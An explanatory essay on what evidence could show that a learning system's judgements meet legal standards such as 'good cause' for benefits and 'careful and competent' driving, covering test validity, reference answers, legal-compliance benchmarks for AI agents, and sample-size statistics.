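# What evidence could show that a learning system's judgement meets a legal standard

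## Legal standards, learning systems and the problem of proof

Many laws require a judgement in each case instead of specifying exactly what people must do. Examples include whether a driver took reasonable care, whether a target was military, and whether someone had good cause for missing an obligation. Public bodies and companies are now considering learning systems for some of these judgements. A learning system is software that developers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Before anyone relies on such a system, somebody has to show that its judgements meet the legal requirement, and it is not at all obvious what evidence would show this.

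In an invented example, a benefits office pays unemployment benefit to people who attend an appointment every two weeks, and cuts the payment of anyone who misses one without "good cause", which the statute does not define. Each month officials read several hundred explanations, such as a late bus, a sick child or a muddled date. The office has kept 20,000 of these files, each with the official's decision, and wants a learning system to take over the decisions. Its managers expect the system to be faster and more consistent, and they may well be right. What would they have to show a court or a claimant to establish that the system judges good cause?

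### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Under a rule, a specified fact settles the legal result. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A driver who goes faster has broken the law, regardless of anything else about the trip. A law that people must drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because someone has to apply a general principle to the weather and traffic. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while whoever judges the case gives a standard its content afterwards.

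The benefits office could use a rule such as "A claimant who has not telephoned by 9 a.m. loses a week's benefit." An ordinary program could apply this rule without judgement, but the rule would punish a claimant who was unconscious in an ambulance at 9 a.m. and spare one who phoned in time to say he would rather go fishing. Legislators write standards to avoid such results when too many different facts might matter to list in advance. Korobkin explains that rules take more work to write, while standards leave more work to the people who decide cases, so rules suit disputes that recur in the same form. Missed appointments don't clearly suit either, because they are very frequent but also very varied.

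Actual law often mixes rules and standards. Korobkin describes a spectrum between them, along which a standard can move towards a rule. If one court finds a flat without heating unfit to live in, and later courts treat that decision as settling the point, the standard "habitable" now includes a rule about heating. In US benefits law, the Social Security Administration (SSA) may refuse disability benefits to an applicant who misses a medical examination without a good reason. SSA's *§ 404.1518. If you do not appear at a consultative examination* (1980) gives illness, late notice and a death in the immediate family as examples of good reasons, leaves the list open, and requires officials to consider the person's physical, mental, educational and linguistic limitations. British legislation does not specify what counts as good cause for missing a medical assessment, so a vast range of considerations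 can be relevant, as Dubash notes in *What's a 'good reason'?*. JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* proposes putting the examples from official guidance into statute and adding a category for anything else the official considers reasonable.

That guidance comes from *Advice for decision making* (2013), a staff manual from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, which last updated it in November 2026. *ADM Chapter K2* treats "good reason" as modern wording for "good cause" and has officials ask whether the facts would probably have led a reasonable person to act as the claimant did. Two of its examples concern people who missed an interview by mistake. Jeremy mixed up two dates around a bank holiday. He had attended on the same morning every fortnight for months and nothing unusual was going on in his life, and the official finds no good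 reason. Ada forgot her interview. She had three young children, an ex-husband who had stopped paying maintenance, and a letter telling her that her electricity was about to be cut off, and she had never missed an appointment before. The official finds good reason. Neither a rule that forgetting never counts nor a rule that honest mistakes always count would decide both cases correctly.

A learning system may turn a standard into a rule without anyone choosing that. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 language models (systems trained on large amounts of text) and surveyed 500 people on the same subjects. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied much less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering to make repairs, most models answered 24 hours almost every time. The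 typical answer also differed on some questions. For how long a government may detain an immigrant before removal, the median answer was 10 days among people and 90 among models. The researchers gave the models no facts of a case and told them to answer with only a number and no reasoning. The study therefore shows the models' defaults, and a model given Ada's whole file might do better. Still, a benefits office that looked only at its system's consistency could mistake a hidden rule for good judgement.

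### Training, testing and use

Suppose the office builds its system from the 20,000 files. Developers start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The program takes in a file and produces a score for good cause. A training procedure compares the score with the official's decision, adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the score closer to that decision, and moves on to the next file. After many rounds, the scores agree with the officials' decisions most of the time, although no one has written down what good cause means.

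Agreement on the training files proves little, since the program may in effect have memorised them. Developers therefore hold some files back from training, say 2,000, run the finished system on them, and count how often its output matches the reference answer, here the official's recorded decision. The office could also skip most of the training by giving a general-purpose language model the statute and some written guidance and asking it to decide each file, but that system would need the same test.

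*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that when developers split one dataset at random, the same flaw can end up in both the training files and the held-back files. For example, if one branch of the office refused nearly everybody and used its own printed form, a system could learn to refuse claimants because of the form's layout. It would still score well, because the held-back files include the same branch and the same form.

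Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use. A bus strike or a move to video appointments could cause it. Mukundan and colleagues list changes in population, policy and methods of measurement among the causes. They also cite research on software for detecting pneumonia whose performance varied from hospital to hospital, with evidence that it could exploit information specific to each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. One study it cites found that medical models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Doctors would also give some poor answers over that many conversations, but the finding matters for proof because good test scores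 had not ruled such answers out.

The system's reasoning is also opaque, meaning that people cannot reliably read or check how it gets from input to output. The office's developers could print out every parameter and still not learn why the system refused a particular claimant. A language model will supply a fluent explanation, but that explanation is more output and may not describe what produced the decision. Eric Posner, a law professor who runs experiments on AI judging, made this point in a lecture summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* People are not fully transparent either. *Judge AI* (2026), by Posner and Shivam Saran, discusses an experiment in which sympathy for a defendant seemed to influence human judges, who avoided mentioning it in their reasons.

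### Good results, careful conduct, proper reasons

What the office has to prove depends on whether the law requires a good result, careful conduct, or a decision made for proper reasons. Many laws combine these. Suppose a claimant, Maria, missed her appointment because an ambulance had taken her father to hospital, and the system finds that she had good cause.

If only the result counts, the office needs to show that this answer, and enough others like it, are correct. It collects cases with reference answers and counts the errors. British officials decide whether there is good reason on the balance of probabilities (whether it is more likely than not), so the law already tolerates some wrong answers, though it does not specify how many.

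The difficulty lies in the reference answers. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A passenger was severely injured in a car accident, and the court had to choose between the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering, and that of Nebraska, which does not. In some versions, the court had to follow a rule and use the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, it had to follow a standard and choose whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. GPT-5 gave the answer designated as correct in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The judges did so 52% of the time.

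The result is strong evidence that GPT-5 can find and apply a legal test in a long file. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model judges where a standard leaves real room for discretion, so it does not establish that the model judges better than judges. The experiment's designers built the standard to yield a single answer, the law of the state where both parties lived, but Posner and Saran are not certain that the standard requires it. The judges leaned towards the state without a cap, choosing it in 69% of decisions although it was the set answer in 54%. They may have been wrong, or they may have used the discretion that a standard gives them to compensate a badly injured woman in full.

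Careful conduct is a separate matter from the outcome. A driver who races through a village has driven carelessly even if he hits nobody. DWP expects its officials to take care in reaching a decision. They should check the claimant's history and journal notes and not rely only on the adviser's referral. They should allow time for a reply, usually five working days by post and longer for someone who is in hospital or needs evidence from a third party. They should also watch for difficulties that the claimant has not disclosed. If the system found for Maria without taking any of these steps, it reached the right answer carelessly, and it is likely to decide wrongly against the next claimant, who wrote one embarrassed line about "family trouble".

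A score on complete files is almost no help here. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about medical advice, where a system may do well on cases that supply every relevant finding and still be poor at deciding what to ask. The office would need records of what information the system had in each case and how long claimants had to reply. It would also need trials in which testers remove a document and see whether the system asks for it or decides without it. Some of the evidence would concern the office more than the software, such as who reads the system's requests and what happens when a claimant does not answer.

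Now suppose that the system had the full file and decided in Maria's favour because her explanation was long, and long explanations had usually succeeded in the past. The result would be right and the procedure careful, but the reason would have nothing to do with good cause. This would matter in American administrative law, where, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the decision-maker gave. To test for this flaw, the office could shorten Maria's letter without changing its facts and run the file again, or keep the length and remove the mention of the hospital. That would show whether the decision depends on the facts or the length in those cases. Looking inside the system is harder because, according to Kolt and colleagues, current methods for explaining AI outputs are often unreliable.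 A clear view of the computation might show which features raised a score, but Mukundan and colleagues argue that it would not show what anyone is entitled to conclude about the person from that score.

### The chain of proof

A complete proof for the benefits office would have six links, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. The standard. The office states what the law requires, including whether it demands a result, conduct, reasons or some mixture, and who has to prove what. In Britain the ministry must first show that the claimant failed to meet a requirement; the claimant then has to show good reason.
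2. The test. It turns that statement into cases with reference answers. The worry at this link is construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Matching past officials is not the same as judging good cause.
3. The sample. Twenty correct answers out of twenty are encouraging, but they are compatible with a system that fails quite often. The office needs enough cases to support a claim about its error rate.
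4. The working conditions. Results from last year's files have to carry over to next year's claimants, through bus strikes and changes of policy.
5. The reasons. Where the law cares why a decision came out as it did, or where the tests leave gaps that only an understanding of the system could fill, the office needs evidence about what drives the outputs.
6. The overall argument. Someone has to join these pieces into a case for using the system for a stated purpose, and say what would count against it.

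Strong evidence for one link in the argument does not make up for a break in another. If a system matched all 2,000 decisions made by officials who were too harsh, that would be strong evidence that the system is too harsh as well.

Four official procedures are already meant to supply some of this proof. In a weapons legal review, a state checks for itself whether it could lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare. In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation gives a structured account of the harms an automated decision system may cause, and the safeguards against them, before using the system. In medical AI approval, a regulator examines the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes to patients. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

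## Turning a legal standard into a test

A test for good cause needs cases, a reference answer for each one, and some reason to think that a high-scoring system judges good cause well. The benefits office has plenty of cases, but good reference answers and a reason to trust the score are much harder to get. Britain's Department for Transport has been working on the same problem for self-driving cars, which have to match a "careful and competent" human driver.

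### Construct, internal and external validity

Mukundan and colleagues divide the problem into construct, internal and external validity. Construct validity is whether an output means what its users take it to mean. The office wants to read a high score as "this claimant probably had good cause", but its developers trained the system to predict what an official would decide. These differ wherever officials were too harsh or too lenient. Construct validity is stronger for software that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, such as damaged blood vessels, and the eye specialists who supplied the reference answers were looking for those signs. A file of letters and phone notes contains no comparable sign of good cause.

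More files of the same kind would not help. Suppose officials found good cause in 30% of the files. Perhaps 30% of claimants had good cause and the officials recognised all of them, or perhaps 40% had it and the officials missed one in four. Both accounts fit the same letters and decisions. In Mukundan and colleagues' notation, *o* is everything on record, *z* is the hidden fact, and *q*(*z*|*o*) is a theory of how likely the hidden fact is, given the record. Every such theory gives a joint distribution *p*(*o*)*q*(*z*|*o*), and summing it over *z* returns the same *p*(*o*), so no theory fits the records better than another. The office needs another kind of evidence, which it could get by, for example, interviewing a sample of refused claimants and checking their stories with hospitals and bus companies.

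Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the conclusion within the setting studied. Mukundan and colleagues use the term more broadly than usual; it normally concerns cause and effect. Suppose clerks add "payment restored" to a file after a favourable decision. If the developers forget to remove these notes, the system can get the answer from them. Or suppose many claimants explained themselves by telephone and nobody wrote down what they said. The officials heard explanations that are missing from the system's data, so it can match their decisions only through a substitute such as the claimant's age or district. It might still score quite well without having judged any of those explanations.

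External validity is whether the result holds for the people, times and working arrangements involved when the office uses the system. Working arrangements are easy to overlook. The office might test its system on files that officials prepared, then let claimants type their explanations into a chatbot. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those helped by a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well alone. One cause was that people gave the models incomplete information, and a worried claimant would probably do the same.

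### Where reference answers come from

Past decisions are the easiest source to obtain. The office has 20,000 of them, made by people with the legal authority to decide. But the decisions also reflect haste, local habits and missing evidence. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about arrest records, which depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. Past decisions also leave out claimants who gave up before anyone opened a file. Correcting every clerical error in the files would not fix that omission or the decisions of a harsh branch.

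The office could instead pay experienced lawyers to decide 2,000 files without seeing the original decisions, much as medical researchers use panels of clinicians. The lawyers would have more time than the officials had, but they would see only the paper files and could not telephone Ada to ask what had happened that week. They may also have learned from the same manual, so their agreement could come from a shared convention rather than the merits of the case.

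Later outcomes may be available for only some cases or measure the wrong thing, though they seem more objective because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. For good cause, the closest thing is probably the result of an appeal, but only some claimants appeal, and a mother of three whose electricity is about to be cut off may well not. As an example of measuring the wrong thing, Mukundan and colleagues cite health spending, which some have treated as a measure of medical need even though people with poor access to care spend less. Crashes are a similarly flawed measure of careful driving, because someone else can hit a careful driver.

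### What imperfect answers do to a score

Suppose each file has two possible answers, a panel decides 90% of files correctly, a system decides 98% correctly, and their errors are independent. The system and the panel agree when both are right (0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%) or both are wrong (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%), so the system agrees with the panel on 88.4% of files. A perfect system would agree with the panel on 90%.

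On 2,000 files, the office would see 232 apparent errors, but the system would be right in 196 of them and the panel in 36. A rival system that had learned to copy the panel exactly, including its mistakes, would score 100% while being right 90% of the time, so an office that chose by score would buy the worse system.

If the office knew how accurate the panel was, it could correct for the panel's errors. If the panel's accuracy is *p*, the system and panel agree at rate *A*, and their errors are independent, the system's accuracy is (*A* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1). Agreement of 88.4% gives 98% if the panel is right 90% of the time, but 95.7% if the panel is right 92% of the time. This small change in an assumption that the office can't easily check more than doubles the estimated number of wrong decisions.

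Better reference answers help more. If three independent panels of this quality decided every file and the office took the majority view, the reference answers would be right 97.2% of the time. Real panels share training and guidance, so the gain would be smaller. The office could also ask a senior lawyer to review each file on which the system and the panel disagree, without telling her which answer came from the system. She should also review a sample of the files on which they agree, because any errors they share will be found only there.

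### When competent lawyers disagree

This arithmetic assumes that every file has a correct answer. Many do. Any competent lawyer would agree that Maria had good cause, because her father was in an ambulance. But suppose a claimant missed his appointment because he was at a job interview, and did not think to tell the office. Ten lawyers might split seven to three on whether he had good cause, all with respectable reasons.

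If each lawyer independently has a 70% chance of accepting such an excuse, two lawyers will agree on only 58% of these files (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system that disagrees with a particular lawyer on 42% of them does no worse than a second lawyer would. For these files, it makes more sense to call a decision correct if a competent official could defend it than to count every disagreement as an error. Courts often take this approach when they review an official's use of discretion.

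The office should therefore have its panel members vote separately and record each vote, not just the majority view. Where the panel is nearly unanimous, a decision by the system that differs from the panel's counts as an error. Where the panel splits, the office also has to look at the pattern of the system's decisions across files. A system that refused every claimant in the contested files might never make an indefensible decision, but it would still be harsher than any lawyer on the panel. The office could also vary irrelevant details, such as the claimant's name, and check that the system's decision stays the same.

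Mukundan and colleagues suggest handling this kind of doubt by asking whether the proposed action would be justified under every credible interpretation of the evidence. Cutting someone's benefit in a seven-to-three case would not pass this test. The office could send those cases to a person, but its officials would then save less time than it had hoped.

### "Careful and competent" driving

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as Britain's existing legal benchmark for whether a human driver is driving safely. A court applies it after the event, to one driver on one occasion. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a self-driving vehicle may use public roads without a human monitoring it, the authorities must decide whether it can travel "safely and legally" on future journeys.

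The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles to guide this decision. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. According to the government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Vehicle Certification Agency will consider the statement when it authorises vehicles, and a separate regulator will consider it once they are on the road.

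The wording took years to settle. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. In 2022 the Commissions recommended that ministers choose and publish a standard. The government at the time proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

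The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) keeps that standard. The department considers it higher than the average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act would have allowed a stricter standard, but the department argues that nobody has defined one. When it asked what better-than-careful driving would look like, many answers repeated what people had said about careful driving. The department also wanted to match international rules and feared that a stricter standard would delay vehicles that could save lives. The crash record of the US operator Waymo somewhat supports that concern.

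The department then proposed ten principles. In summary, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users
2. stay under control at all times, including during unexpected events
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly
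6. improve road safety for all, with no disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services and respond to their instructions
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates, with any comparison to human drivers based on similar places and on British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

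This is progress, since an examiner can set up a roadworks diversion or an approaching ambulance and watch what happens. But most of the principles are still standards. The explanatory notes include taking "contextually appropriate action" against hazards and being "considerate" around pedestrians and cyclists. Someone still has to decide how much room a considerate driver gives a wobbling cyclist. The parts about speed limits and road signs come closest to rules.

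#### Behaviours instead of a number

Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department chose to rely on behaviours instead, for several reasons. A numerical target would need a lot of driving data, and Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply it. A fair comparison is difficult because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Officials also have to decide before the vehicles have driven enough to produce crash statistics. Finally, members of the public in six workshops readily described careful driving as a set of behaviours, and seldom as a statistic.

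These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the condition of entry, but weaker reasons to have no number at all. The Act already requires the government to assess the fleet's safety every year, and announcing a figure in advance would let everyone know what result would count as failure.

The behavioural approach depends on construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The department believes that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. A similar inference works for human learners. An examiner who sees a learner check her mirrors and slow down near a school can infer a lot about how she will drive next week, because people who can do these things usually have the other abilities that driving needs. A learning system might do them equally well and then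 fail to recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. The same behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's ability, so a machine's test needs to be longer and include more unusual situations.

Regulators are nonetheless starting from the human driving test. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially for commercial pilot schemes. For its assessment of automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding definition of a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

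The department left explainability out of the principles. It thinks explainability and cyber security are both better covered elsewhere in the regulatory system. It refers readers to a separate paper for cyber security but doesn't say where explainability should be covered. For now, the proposed test concerns what the vehicle does, not why it does it. That fits a standard about conduct, but it leaves officials relying on observed behaviour to predict how a vehicle will handle situations they never tested.

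#### The UN rules and the months since

Also in June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The draft, as the Department for Transport quotes it, uses the same standard of a competent and careful human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials, and monitor vehicles after release. These evidence requirements give the test more structure, but they do not settle what a careful driver would do at a particular junction.

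UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the department expected early 2027. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that two texts went to the June vote, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. This may explain the different dates.

Britain's consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an industry association, supports the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reports that in November MPs debated the safety of automated vehicles and a motor industry body called for mandatory competence requirements for the technicians who work on them. The government has promised a formal response to the consultation, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

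### Scoring AI agents on obeying the law

Researchers have also built tests of whether AI agents (language models that can use software tools to carry out a task) obey the law. The tests cover several areas of law, including military targeting. Two of them show how much the results depend on how the designers write the law into the answer key.

Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 ordinary office requests for *EU-Agent-Bench* and expanded them to 600 by rewording. The requests cover data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. In one, an agent at a car insurer is asked to summarise a dashcam video, including relevant sounds. Its audio tool has separate settings for horns, collisions and voices. The answer key marks voice detection as unlawful because the people recorded have not agreed to it. The researchers ran each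 request ten times and counted a run as legal if the agent chose no forbidden setting.

Of seven models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting legally in 55.3% of runs, and Qwen3 14B did worst, at 38.1%. The margins of error overlap slightly even for these two. Including the text of the relevant law in Gemini's instructions made almost no difference.

These results are poor, but it is less clear what they measure. Data protection law allows some uses of personal data without consent, such as those a contract requires, and the researchers acknowledge that their answer key ignores these justifications. An agent could therefore lose marks for something a court would allow. In the published scenario, the agent's instructions tell it to be as comprehensive as possible, to call a tool immediately and not to ask for permission. A careful employee who was unsure about the voices would ask someone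 first, but the instructions discourage this and the test covers only the agent's first move. The researchers also discarded runs in which the agent did not use the tool needed for the task, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst-affected category.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) addresses a narrower question with a more definite answer. Agents had to pick an image from a folder of 200 for a hiking website, a T-shirt or an investor presentation. Half the images were free to use, from the US National Park Service, and the rest were copyrighted stock photographs of similar content and quality. An agent could tell them apart reliably only by opening a file's copyright notice. The researchers tested 11 models, with 240 runs for each combination of job and instruction, and gave the same jobs to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often each group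 chose a copyrighted image, as a range across jobs and models.

| Instruction | People | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Reminder to respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Request to hurry | 33–39% | 40–48% | 48–55% |
| Request to hurry and not worry about copyright | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

A random choice would be a copyrighted image half the time, and without a reminder most models did only a little better than that. People were not much better. The reminder helped both, especially people, although the figures for people probably rest on only about fifteen participants per combination. Proprietary models violated copyright less often when told not to worry about it than when told nothing. Hui and colleagues suggest that the mere mention of copyright may have made the models more careful.

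The researchers also read the records of 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45% of them, the agent had never opened the copyright notice. This is evidence about conduct as well as results, and it suggests an easy remedy, since a company can make its software check the notice every time.

The answer key is reliable because the researchers removed the parts of copyright law that call for judgement. Each image is either free to use or forbidden under US law, the only law considered. None has a complicated licence or a plausible defence of fair use, which permits some copying depending on its purpose and effect. The benchmark tests whether an agent looks up a legal fact and acts on it. An agent with a perfect score could still be very bad at deciding whether a parody takes too much of the original.

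### What mathematical proof can and cannot settle

A mathematical proof can cover every case, while a test covers only a sample, so proof is attractive to anyone who has to show that a system obeys the law. Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees and probabilistic specifications as possible levels of assurance for AI systems that follow legal rules.

Suppose the office's programmers want to show that the program that opens claimants' letters can never crash with a memory error, such as reading past the end of the memory that holds the letter. Ordinary testing could not establish this because there are far too many possible letters to try, but a proof could cover them all.

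Such a proof is possible because programmers can define a memory error exactly. Given the program and the definition, a computer can check every step of the proof. The benefits office could define some of its legal duties just as exactly. It could then try to prove that its software never cuts a payment before the deadline for a reply, or never issues a refusal without an official's approval. These properties matter to claimants, and the office should prove them if it can.

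It cannot do the same for "refuses only claimants who lack good cause", because nobody has an exact definition of good cause to give the proof checker. If the office wrote one, perhaps a list of acceptable excuses, it could prove that the software followed the list. But the office would have replaced the standard with a rule, and whether that rule treats someone like Ada fairly would remain a legal question. Similarly, engineers might prove that a car's software never selects a speed above the limit it has on record. The proof would not show that the camera read the sign correctly, or that the limit was a careful speed on an icy road outside a school.

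## How many cases a test needs

The benefits office cannot prove mathematically that its system judges good cause correctly, so it has to run the system on a sample of files and count the errors. Suppose the panel's answers are right and the system matches all of them on 300 files. The system will probably still misjudge some of the thousands of future claimants, so the office needs to know how high the system's true error rate could be.

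### The rule of three

Let *p* be the proportion of all cases that the system gets wrong. The chance that it decides one randomly chosen case correctly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it decides *n* independent cases correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2%, the chance of 300 correct decisions would be about 0.2%, so the office can rule out that error rate. If *p* were 0.5%, the chance would be 22%, which is far too high for the office to rule that rate out.

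If a system makes no errors in *n* test cases, statisticians by convention rule out any error rate *p* that would give that result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

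With 300 clean cases, the office can claim an error rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean cases, but it has only 20,000 files.

A single error raises the bound to about 1.6%. This is the value of *p* at which the chance of at most one error is 5%, found by solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + 300*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ = 0.05. The table gives exact bounds for up to three errors, and the size of test that would still support a claim of "below 1%".

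| Errors | Upper bound with 300 cases | Cases needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

If the office finds one error in 300 files, it should not add 173 files and accept a total of one error in 473, because that makes a bad system more likely to pass. A system that is wrong exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the first test, but a 7.5% chance of passing either the first or the extended one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same restriction in road tests of automated vehicles. If a hazardous event occurs before the car has covered the planned distance, the engineers may have to modify the system and start a new test, and they cannot simply extend the old one. If the benefits office repairs its system and tests it again, it would also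 need new files, because its developers would have used the old errors to make the repair.

A test that allows no errors will often fail good systems too. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the rate the office allows, would fail a 300-file test 78% of the time. The office would do better to use all 2,000 of its held-back files and decide in advance to accept up to 12 errors. A system with a 1% error rate would still pass less than 5% of the time, but one with a 0.5% error rate would pass 79% of the time.

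### Cases that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, so that an error on one does not change the chance of an error on the next, but real files come in clusters. An official who abbreviates everything writes hundreds of notes in the same style, and a system that misreads one of them will probably misread others. The same claimant may also appear in several files with the same sick child.

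Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors on two cases from the same group. The errors are unrelated if ρ is 0, and if it is 1 the system gets every case in a group right or every case wrong. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same amount of information.

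Suppose the office tests 3,000 files, 50 from each of 60 officials, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 3,000 files give about as much information as 870 independent files. If the system makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.34%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent files would give. Even an unlimited number of files from these 60 officials would be equivalent to no more than 1,200 independent files. Taking 10 files from each of 300 officials would keep the total at 3,000 but make it equivalent to about 2,070 independent files.

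A test without errors contains no information about how errors cluster, so the office has to choose ρ some other way. It could estimate ρ from the errors of an earlier version of the system, or try several values and report the least favourable bound. This correction is approximate when errors are very rare, but it is much better than assuming ρ is zero.

Test designers can create the same problem by rewording or repeating cases. EU-Agent-Bench's 600 office requests are variations on 60, and running each one ten times does not produce 6,000 separate legal problems. GPT-5's 200 correct answers about the car accident in Kansas or Nebraska put an upper bound of 1.5% on the model's error rate for that accident and its variations, but they put no bound on its error rate in other cases.

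### The same flaw in every decision

Suppose the office decides 6,000 cases a year and its officials get 1% of them wrong. That makes about 60 errors with various causes, such as tiredness or a misread date. Now suppose a system refuses every claimant whose explanation an interpreter wrote down and decides all other cases correctly. If those claimants make up 1% of all claimants and all had good cause, the system also makes 60 errors a year.

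The totals are equal, but the second office has in effect shut out people who need an interpreter. Its ordinary safeguards also work less well. A claimant refused by a harsh official may get a kinder one if she tries again, but the system would refuse her every time, and a second opinion from another copy of it would repeat the mistake. A flaw can also appear suddenly, because one update changes every decision overnight. Human officials can share errors too, but they seldom all start making the same one at once.

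A single repair can correct a shared flaw everywhere, but the office has to find the flaw first. A random sample of 300 files would contain about three interpreted explanations on average, and about 5% of the time it would contain none. If only one claimant in 1,000 used an interpreter, the sample would contain none 74% of the time. The office should therefore supplement its random sample with a separate test for each kind of claimant it has reason to worry about.

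### How sure an approver should be

The 95% level is only a convention. How sure the office should be depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. Let *q* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system meets the standard. Let *L* be the harm from approving a system that does not meet it, and *B* the harm from refusing one that does. The expected harm is (1 − *q*)*L* for approval and *qB* for refusal, so approval has the lower expected harm when *q* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*).

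For the benefits office, *L* includes the claimants who go without food money until somebody notices the fault. *B* includes the officials' time and the wrong decisions they would go on making if the office turned down a better system. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the office should approve the system when it is more than 90% sure. If they are equally bad, 50% is enough. An office that insists on 95% is treating a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

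The office can also partly control how much harm a bad system would do. If it started with a trial in which an official checked every refusal before any money stopped, the harm would be much smaller, and the office could begin with much less certainty about the system.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a tradeoff in releasing driverless cars early. Companies that do so might improve their cars faster and save more lives overall, but a crash involving an immature car could cause a public backlash that stops the whole industry.

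The test result alone does not determine *q*, the probability that a system which passed is acceptable. A 95% bound means that a system with an unacceptable error rate would pass at most 5% of the time, but *q* also depends on what share of the systems tested are bad. Suppose good systems have an error rate of 0.1% and bad ones a rate of 1%. A good system then has a 74% chance of getting through 300 files without an error, and a bad one has a 5% chance. If half of the systems on the market are good, a system that makes no errors is 94% likely to be good. If only one in ten is good, the probability is 63%. With a threshold of 90%, the office should approve the system in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though the test result is the same.

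### Which people to compare it with

Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends partly on how often officials make errors. If they get 8% of files wrong, an office that insists on 1% and rejects the system will leave its claimants worse off. The office could measure the officials' rate by giving them the same files as the system, under their normal workload, and scoring both against the same panel. If the officials' rate is 8%, a test of a few hundred files could be enough to show that a system is better. Twelve errors in 300 files, for example, would give an upper bound of about 6.4% on the system's error rate.

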